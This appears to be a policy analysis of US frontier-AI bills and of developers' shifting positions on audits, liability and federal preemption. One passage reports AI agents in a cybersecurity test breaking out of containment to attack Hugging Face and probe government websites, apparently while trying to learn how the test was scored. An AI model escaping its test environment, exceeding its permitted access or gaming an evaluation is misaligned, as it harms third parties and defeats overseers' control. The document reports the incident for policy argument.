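SB 1119 overlaps with frontier legislation mainly on audits. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), staff suggested aligning the bill's audit rules with SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on AI auditors. Encode, which sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, supported SB 1119 and wanted it to be stronger. Drafters of federal bills that would override state AI laws have exempted laws that protect minors. OpenAI (2026) now lists youth safety and frontier model safety side by side in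 its policy agenda.

Cases of chatbots flattering suicidal teenagers are poor evidence that a more capable model could help someone build a biological weapon. They are more relevant to whether companies find problems early and report them. Committee staff describe a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier over posts about gun violence but had not told Canadian police, and it learned only after the shooting that she had opened another. A supporter of incident reporting could cite that case in a debate on a chatbot bill or a frontier AI bill, although requiring companies to alert police would still take a specific rule.

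TechNet's main reply to SB 1119 was that there was "no empirical record" of how well SB 243 worked. That was a fair objection, because SB 243 had only just taken effect and companies' first annual reports are not due until July 2027. But TechNet also noted that the legislature had removed audits from SB 243 after industry lobbying, and audits would have supplied part of that record.

### Insiders as witnesses

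Employees of AI companies can also testify from experience. In 2024 they signed "A Right to Warn" and the letter asking Newsom to approve SB 1047. Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026, and some employees resigned that September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity in the company had vested.

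Giving up money is good evidence that someone means what they say. It doesn't make a forecast of extinction more accurate, though a researcher may have seen unreleased models. Insiders are most useful to legislators on matters of fact, such as which tests a company skipped or what its managers knew, because documents and other witnesses can confirm or refute their accounts. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover disclosures of this kind.

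Insiders who speak out are also unrepresentative. Colleagues who think the risk is manageable have little reason to resign or write letters, but worried employees may also keep quiet because they hold equity or want to work in the industry again. We can therefore learn little about what most staff believe from the number of signatures.

### What one incident proves

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 could call the harms it was meant to prevent theoretical. That argument weakened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. In September, the Associated Press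 reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

Politicians soon responded to the break-in. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over it, and in October the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks with company representatives and recently departed employees as witnesses. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. That was a stronger demand than it had made during the fight over SB 1047, but it had already preferred federal to state law.

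Advocates should be more careful about citing the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies, which an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so it would not have been a response to that disclosure.

The break-in shows that AI agents can get out of a test and attack a real company, so opponents can no longer dismiss that possibility as fiction. It is much weaker evidence of how often this will happen, because that depends on how many similar tests ended without trouble. It also falls far short of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines one. To argue from this incident to a catastrophe, a supporter has to claim that more capable agents would do more damage and that developers would still fail to contain them. The incident supports the second claim more than the first.

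Opponents of new restrictions can cite companies' responses to argue that developers correct mistakes without being forced to. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. OpenAI's decision to pause training of its latest models fits the same argument. Supporters of restrictions can answer that OpenAI acted after its agents had already reached other people's systems, and that the company alone decides when it is safe to resume.

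SB 53 was already law when the agents broke into Hugging Face. Opponents can say that the law imposed paperwork and prevented nothing, while supporters can say that a disclosure law was never going to be enough. The law's reporting rules may not have covered the break-in, since they leave out most near misses. The break-in is therefore a more direct argument for widening those rules than for any particular limit on what developers may build.

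## How do developers' strategies differ from bill to bill?

In August 2026, about six weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) pointed out that people usually expect companies to prefer fewer rules. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, and as recently as April 2026 it had backed an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Anthropic has also changed its position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called regulation premature in June 2024, but in June 2026 he asked for rules that could block a model's release.

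A company may endorse a bill because it believes in the bill, expects to gain from it, or sees that it is going to pass anyway. A single endorsement isn't enough to distinguish these motives, but the company's positions on a series of bills can help, especially where it backed something it stood to lose from or took a position before the outcome was clear.

### New York: the RAISE Act moves towards SB 53

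Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025, and the legislature passed it in June. The June text covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. Like SB 1047, it banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would have died if Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by the end of the year.

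The technology industry lobbied against the bill during those months. The sponsors pointed to the developers that had volunteered to follow the EU's code of practice, and opponents could cite AEI's estimate of the hours compliance would take.

OpenAI objected to separate state rules in a letter to Newsom in August 2025, while Hochul was still deciding. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to recognise federal and international frameworks as a way of complying with state law. The sponsors cited developers' commitments elsewhere to show that developers could afford to comply with a state law, while OpenAI cited such frameworks to argue that separate state duties were unnecessary.

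In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that some of the 1,000 bills then before state legislatures could create a patchwork of rules. It asked readers to imagine the Space Race if state rules had held back work on transistors. Presumably few of those bills concerned frontier models, and the Space Race example is hypothetical, so neither the number of bills nor the example is evidence that RAISE would have slowed anyone down. But a governor who worries about a patchwork can easily respond by copying another state's law.

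Hochul first proposed replacing almost the whole bill with text modelled on SB 53. Legislators resisted, and the two sides settled on using SB 53 as the base and adding several stricter provisions. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after the legislature promised to pass the agreed amendments in its next session.

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as agreed, December 2025 | SB 53 |
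|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as New York's agreed text |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Harm the law addresses | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same as New York's agreed text |
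| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

The largest concessions to industry were dropping the ban and cutting the penalties by 90 percent. The new definition of a covered developer also mostly leaves out companies that spend heavily on training before they sell much, though the June text would have covered them. In other respects the act became broader or stayed stricter than California's. The agreed text halved the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe. Developers must describe their safety measures "in detail", where California asks only for their "approach", and they must pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services that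 oversees them.

New York also dropped a requirement for independent audits, although accounts differ about when. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the state passed the requirement and then dropped it after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* says only that the original version included the requirement and that industry opposition led to its removal. The final law has no audit requirement and no whistleblower provisions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

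OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the act once Hochul had signed it. By then the law required little of them that California did not already require, so they gave up almost nothing by supporting it. OpenAI's position was also unclear, because a month earlier a super PAC backed by the company's president, Greg Brockman, and by a16z had announced that it would try to defeat Bores.

### OpenAI's liability bill in Illinois

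Until 2026 OpenAI had mostly opposed bills that might make it liable for harm. In Illinois it supported a bill that would limit developers' liability, according to a *Wired* report quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). The bill, SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer also had to publish a safety plan, but Munis (2026) found nothing in the bill to enforce that duty, in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*.

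Suppose a developer skips a safety test that its competitors all run, and someone then uses its model to make a pathogen that kills 500 people. In an ordinary negligence case, the families could argue that a reasonable developer would have run the test. Under SB 3444, they would have had to prove recklessness, which roughly means that the developer knew about a serious danger and ignored it. If the pathogen had killed 50 people instead, the bill's liability shield would not have applied, so a careless company would have been better protected from lawsuits after the larger disaster.

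PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice defended "approaches like" SB 3444, saying they reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses "small and big" use the technology. A published safety plan might reduce risk a little, but a liability shield does not, and it removes one financial reason to be careful. The usual argument for limiting liability is that one disaster could bankrupt a company that had taken reasonable care, but SB 3444 also covered companies that had not.

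Two law professors told Munis much the same. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that for highly dangerous activities the company's state of mind typically doesn't matter, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set "the bar very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible". Weil has worked with legislators on bills that would increase developers' liability, so he was not neutral, but he accurately described the trade as near-total protection in exchange for a weak requirement.

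Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That exaggerates a little, because the bill didn't protect reckless developers or cover smaller disasters. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which required public plans for safety and child protection, set up a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death.

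OpenAI changed course in May, when Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with national standards, and that people had mistaken its silence about the safe harbor for an endorsement. Her explanation is hard to accept because, according to Transformer, the sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI", and the safe harbor was the bill's most important provision. Radice's statement in April had also praised the bill's approach without making any exception.

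### Why SB 315 became law

In the same month, OpenAI joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, which Transformer describes as a continuation of SB 3261. The California Assembly's privacy committee later summarised SB 315 as largely a copy of SB 53 with audits added, which suggests that the provisions on children had been removed by then. OpenAI was facing lawsuits over young users' deaths, so it would have had good reason to prefer the bill without those provisions.

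No earlier state law had required the annual independent audits, which are due to start in 2028. A developer must give its auditor access to everything needed to check compliance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists what goes into the auditor's report, including any material departures from the law, the developer's explanation for them, an assessment of its internal controls and the auditors' conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary. Developers must also run an anonymous system for employees to raise concerns, and give anyone who raises one a monthly update on it.

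TechNet, the technology trade association, still objected. Its representative Ninia Linero told a committee on 20 May that the bill would make private companies reach "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certification for auditors. She had a point, as few people have experience of auditing a frontier model. But the auditor's main task under SB 315 is narrower than judging whether a model is safe, which weakens TechNet's objection but also makes the audit less useful. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a developer could follow its own framework exactly, pass the audit and still release something dangerous.

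Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, cited recent events as evidence for it: a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired, an attack on a water utility that involved AI, and Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was too powerful a cyberweapon for public release. The first two involved misuse far below the bill's threshold of 50 casualties. The Mythos example is closer to what the bill covers, but it relies on Anthropic's account of its own product, and Anthropic supported the bill.

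Niedermeyer gave the main argument for companies that would have preferred a federal law. In April she told senators that Illinois, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel" by adopting matching rules. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois legislators added that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US market for AI. That share matters less than it seems to, because anyone can read a safety framework that a developer publishes for one state.

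The House passed SB 315 unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, with the audits a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). (Dougherty gives 2028 for the whole law, probably because of the audits.)

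Several things helped the bill. Its drafters could copy most of the text from laws that developers already had to follow, the audits were still more than a year away, and Congress had passed nothing, which Pritzker gave as a reason to sign. The support of OpenAI and Anthropic probably mattered most for the audits. New York had dropped its audit requirement under pressure from industry, while Illinois kept one when these two companies, which would both be audited, said they could accept it. The comparison is rough because Illinois had a different governor and its legislature voted after Anthropic had announced Mythos.

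### California's voluntary verification scheme

California already had a frontier AI law, but successive bills had lost their audit requirements in the legislature. In 2025, the associations CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA and TechCA opposed AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors, arguing that the auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards and adequate resources. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee took this to mean that the main obstacle was a lack of rules for auditors rather than a lack of interest in audits.

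Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 and a revised AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, were meant to supply those rules. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency designates independent verification organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office, says that SB 813 enacts a primary recommendation of the governor's expert panel. This is only partly right, because the panel wanted outsiders to check developers' claims, and SB 813 helps create organisations that could do this but doesn't require the checks.

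The associations that had complained about missing standards also objected to SB 813's plan for setting them. The version before the committee in July gave the job to a new seven-member commission, and CalChamber argued that no seven people could know enough about healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, with public comment and court review. These were reasonable objections, and the final law relies on an existing agency and working groups instead of a new commission. TechNet warned of conflict with similar schemes in Ohio and Connecticut, although companies can ignore a voluntary scheme that doesn't suit them.

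BSA, a trade association for business software companies, made a better argument in August. It said that state designation of verifiers could create an expectation that companies use one, even where another check would work better. Customers or courts might treat a voluntary assessment as compulsory. This may explain why the associations disagreed with OpenAI and Anthropic. The two developers already faced compulsory audits in Illinois, so they stood to benefit from a supply of approved auditors. A payroll software company had no such duty, but might acquire one in practice.

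Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the committee's list of supporters in July. Anthropic endorsed both bills in August, and OpenAI did so on 9 September, hours before Newsom signed them, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. The Assembly had passed SB 813 by 67 to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

Anthropic got a first step towards the compulsory outside testing it had already asked for. In March 2024 it wrote that some form of outside testing would eventually be legally required, but that nobody yet knew what the tests should be. By June 2026 Amodei wanted compulsory tests by qualified third parties for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research by AI systems that could speed up the other three. In its proposal, Anthropic also asked governments to publish standards for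 evaluators and consider licensing them, which is close to what SB 813 does.

The scheme gave OpenAI a way to show that it took safety seriously after a summer of security failures, without taking on new duties. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the company endorsed four bills that day, including one on children's use of companion chatbots, and asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Both companies might also benefit in court. The July amendments to SB 813 made an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. If that clause survived into the final law, a developer can show a jury a good audit but can't use it to end the case. That would be far weaker protection than SB 3444 offered.

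Under a voluntary scheme, the developer chooses its evaluator and usually pays for it. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have restricted what evaluators can see and given them very little time. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, but disputes over what the evaluators may publish began almost immediately. Anthropic also partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation business. An evaluator that depends on one or two developers for its income has a reason to avoid upsetting them, whatever those developers intend. In its own proposal, Anthropic suggested addressing this by having governments fund evaluators or pool money from several sources.

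### Do the companies mean it?

A company acting on sincere belief would take positions that go against its own interests and keep them when they are unpopular. Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 is some evidence of sincerity, since the bill would have protected Anthropic as well, but experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic gave up little by opposing it. Amodei's call for compulsory testing is stronger evidence, because his proposal went further than any of the three state laws and would apply to Anthropic's most valuable products.

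Amodei's reasons have also been fairly consistent. In 2024 Anthropic expected serious misuse within one to three years, and in 2026 he wrote that such risks were "clearly here". His position on testing has changed more. In an interview about SB 53 for KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he said that Anthropic had been wary of SB 1047 because precise tests would be too rigid and soon out of date. He now wants tests with more power over a release than most of those in SB 1047. Letting an agency update the tests, as aviation regulators do, could reconcile the two positions, but the tests could still be too rigid.

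Critics prefer a commercial explanation, the best known being that Anthropic is pursuing regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups. The state laws Anthropic has supported don't fit that charge well. The revenue thresholds in SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 put the heaviest duties on Anthropic itself and spare almost every start-up. Amodei told KQED he liked this feature of SB 53 because Anthropic did not want to "even just be accused of stifling competition". The thresholds are better evidence than his statement, because a company trying to stifle competition would say the same thing.

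A narrower version of the charge is more plausible. Anthropic was already publishing safety frameworks when California began requiring them, so the law cost it less than it would cost a large competitor starting from nothing. This gives Anthropic an advantage, but only over companies that can easily afford to catch up.

The charge is most serious against the 2026 proposal. Amodei wants compulsory testing for models above a threshold of computing power, and his essay, as the committee quotes it, mentions no minimum revenue. A new company with one large model might then need to pass an expensive test before earning anything, while Anthropic could spread the cost over billions of dollars in sales. Exempting companies with little revenue would remove most of that advantage, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, which is the gap Newsom complained about in SB 1047. Regulating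 by danger rather than size therefore means accepting some harm to competition, whether or not the people proposing it stand to gain.

OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is easier to explain commercially than anything Anthropic did. The bill would have reduced a potentially enormous liability in exchange for a document that OpenAI already published. Commercial interest explains OpenAI's later reversal less well, unless the company decided that supporting a bill that would probably fail wasn't worth the damage to its reputation.

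The explanation that best fits OpenAI's record is that it adapts to what is likely to pass. It supported the RAISE Act after Hochul had signed it, and SB 813 on the day Newsom signed it. Transformer suggests that Lehane may simply have been "reading the room", though it also allows for a real change of mind. SB 315 is the main exception. OpenAI endorsed it in mid-May, before the legislature had passed it and while TechNet was still fighting the audits, so the endorsement could have affected the result. The Hugging Face break-in happened two months later, so it can't explain that decision.

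Anthropic usually committed itself earlier. It urged California to pass SB 53 while legislators were still considering it, arguing that the choice was between governing AI "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". But it waited until August to endorse SB 813, and it supported the RAISE Act after negotiations had removed the parts developers disliked most.

If a developer says that it can comply with a law, legislators can treat that as good evidence about the cost to that developer, even if the company is acting from self-interest. But the statement is poor evidence about the cost to its competitors or about whether the law will prevent a disaster.

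### Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz

OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 315, but they did not represent the whole industry. Wisor welcomed the support of "two frontier model companies", and Google and Meta, which had both opposed SB 1047, were not among them. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI asking for their views on SB 53, and most executives stayed neutral in public, according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025).

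KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that a Meta spokesperson called SB 53 "a positive step" after Newsom signed it. Adaptation would predict this response, but Meta may also have had less reason to object, because SB 53 lacked SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, which had threatened Meta's open-weight releases.

a16z is an investor with stakes in many start-ups, so it gains little from rules that only large developers can satisfy, and a good deal from open models that its companies can use for free. Its opposition to SB 1047 is consistent with that interest and also with the belief, which its partners have stated often, that regulation holds back useful technology. On the RAISE Act it went further than writing letters and helped to pay for the campaign against Bores.

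| Company | Bill | Position | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Opposed | Congress should handle national security risks |
| OpenAI | RAISE Act | Supported after signing | Matching state laws can point towards a national standard |
| OpenAI | SB 3444 | Backed in April 2026; rejected the liability shield in May | The bill would help align state and national rules |
| OpenAI | SB 315 | Supported before passage | Matching state laws can point towards a national standard |
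| OpenAI | SB 813 and AB 1405 | Supported on the day of signing | Safeguards should tighten, with mandatory national rules to follow |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Cautious support after amendments | Benefits probably outweigh costs |
| Anthropic | SB 53 | Supported before passage | Governing AI early is better than reacting later |
| Anthropic | RAISE Act | Supported after signing | Congress should build on the state laws |
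| Anthropic | SB 3444 | Opposed | Developers must remain accountable for harm |
| Anthropic | SB 315 | Supported before passage | Transparency needs accountability |
| Anthropic | SB 813 and AB 1405 | Supported in August 2026 | Frontier models need independent testing |
| Meta | SB 53 | Favourable after signing | The law is a step towards balanced regulation |
| Google | SB 53 | Apparently neutral | None in public |
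| a16z | SB 1047 | Opposed | The bill would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment |

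## How is the case for and against overriding state AI laws argued?

OpenAI and the trade associations disagree about audits, but both want Congress to set national rules for AI. Congress could do so without overriding state laws, leaving SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in force alongside a federal law. Since 2025, Republicans in Congress, the White House and a bipartisan pair of House members have all tried to override state AI laws, but by December 2026 Congress had not passed a statute to do so.

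| Date | Attempt | Effect on state laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | A ten-year halt to state AI regulation | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits against state AI laws, and less broadband money for some states | In force |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Asked Congress for one national standard | No law |
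| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | A three-year halt to state laws on how developers build models | The sponsors split it into several bills |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement | A claim that federal law already overrides some state laws | Still a proposal in late November |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No state rules for developers in three areas, with no time limit | In committee |
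| November 2026 | Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act | Only weaker state laws give way | A summary, but no bill text |

### How the moratorium lost

House Republicans put the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their 2025 budget bill without any federal rules to replace them. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes the moratorium's failure to opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans.

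These opponents told different stories. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, defended the right of states to protect their own citizens. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill without noticing the moratorium, also cited states' rights. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which has a large music industry, said the moratorium would let Big Tech go on exploiting children, creators and conservatives. Consumer groups and Democrats talked more about companies escaping responsibility for the harm their products do. Most cast large technology companies as the villain, but each group chose victims its own supporters cared about. They could all oppose a blanket ban without agreeing on how states should use their powers.

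The 99 to 1 vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Blackburn had negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Ted Cruz, its main backer in the Senate, but then withdrew her support. After that the moratorium was bound to lose, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes that a second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed.

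### Preemption without Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directs the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). It also denies states with "onerous" AI laws some funding from a $42.5 billion broadband programme. Democrats and some Trump supporters opposed the order, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

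Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, answered that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right that an order can't do this by itself. The administration has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

But a legal threat can lead a state to change its law even without a ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC complained that the new law, which relies on notices, drops many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause of the change, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original act in 2025.

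Utah representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as SB 53 does, and to write child protection plans for popular chatbots. In February 2026 the White House also put pressure on Fiefia by telling a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

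On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said the framework showed how urgent American leadership in AI was. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

The FTC then turned to a legal argument, voting 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Courts find implied preemption when a company can't obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. Nobody disputes that a valid federal law overrides a state law that truly conflicts with it, but the two sides disagree about whether any federal scheme for AI exists, given that Congress has not passed one. EPIC told the FTC that it had no authority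 to preempt state law, and a policy statement would not bind the courts anyway.

### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. Their draft Great American AI Act, published on 4 June, would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still have regulated how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. They would also have had to hire licensed auditors every six months.

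The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that favours AI regulation, said the draft turned a floor under state law into a "federal ceiling". In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because its preemption was so broad.

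People on both sides described the draft inaccurately. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", which sounds milder than "preempted", but the draft did not distinguish between the two. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". The draft left states most of their powers in those areas and included audits in return. Haworth's argument would have been stronger if she had limited it to state laws governing how developers build models.

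Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). States keep their laws of general application, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and rules for the government's own use of AI.

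The bill no longer limits preemption to three years. Under Section 9, preemption would last until Congress repealed it. In a debate on 1 December, Fiefia still attributed the three-year limit to the bill, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His mistake made the bill sound milder than it was.

Several critics of the June draft welcomed the narrower clause. In *What They’re Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Bullock called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". A press release on Capitol Releases shows that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft's preemption, also supported the bill. Trahan's office picked favourable quotations, but the critics' change of mind was real. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal,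 but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied and still asked for changes.

Even under the narrower clause, state rules could lapse before federal ones exist, because the bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the main rules but Section 9 has no delayed start. AVERI, an institute that works on AI audits, praised the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready.

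Section 9 also protects more companies than the rest of the bill regulates. The federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the preemption clause covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model. A state therefore couldn't require incident reports from the developer of a small but dangerous model, and the federal government wouldn't require them either. Read literally, the clause might still allow a state ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047, because such a ban doesn't clearly fall into any of the three areas. Developers would surely argue in court that the ban conflicted with the federal scheme.

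### How many state laws bind frontier developers?

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state AI bills. OpenAI used a figure of 1,000 in 2025, and CCIA counted 1,134 introduced that year and 131 enacted. About one in nine had become law, so the larger number mostly reflects what legislators were interested in.

CCIA's count of 131 state AI laws included no frontier AI laws because it ended in July, before California enacted SB 53. Adding the two frontier laws signed later that year, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, brings the total to 133, of which 1.5 percent target frontier developers. The true share is lower because states enacted other AI laws after July. Illinois added a third frontier law in 2026.

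The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act cite the same three laws as examples. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the preemption clause "is aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

Frontier developers have to follow other state laws too. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and SB 243 applies to developers that offer companion chatbots. A company with products in every state may well have dozens of AI laws to check. But the FRONTIER Act would leave nearly all of those laws in place, so the number of state AI laws is a poor argument for it. The number would be more relevant to a proposal like the 2025 moratorium.

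### The case for one national rule

When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said it would replace "a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Three states had laws regulating frontier developers, and those laws share most of their text. Where they differ, as on reporting deadlines and audits, a developer can comply with all three by following the strictest rule on each point.

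Schruers gave a better example of a real conflict. Some state laws on online safety require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict collecting or keeping the information needed to do it. A company can't comply with both by following the stricter law. But his example concerns children's safety online, which the FRONTIER Act leaves to the states, so the bill wouldn't resolve the conflict.

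The patchwork argument has a stronger version that doesn't depend on compliance costs. Developers usually release one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state in effect sets the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. Opponents of preemption can answer that a published safety framework doesn't harm residents of other states. That answer works for disclosure laws, but not for a state law that blocked a model's release.

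Schruers also said that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most and could lead some services to withdraw from certain states. This is a serious objection to state laws on the sale and use of AI, but it hardly applies to the three frontier laws, whose heaviest duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

The FRONTIER Act has a lower revenue threshold than the state laws. Its main duties apply to a developer with more than $50 million in revenue over three years, if it has also spent at least $1 billion on AI in that time. A well-funded start-up with $100 million in sales could therefore need a published framework and a yearly audit under the federal bill, while being exempt from the state laws' heaviest duties.

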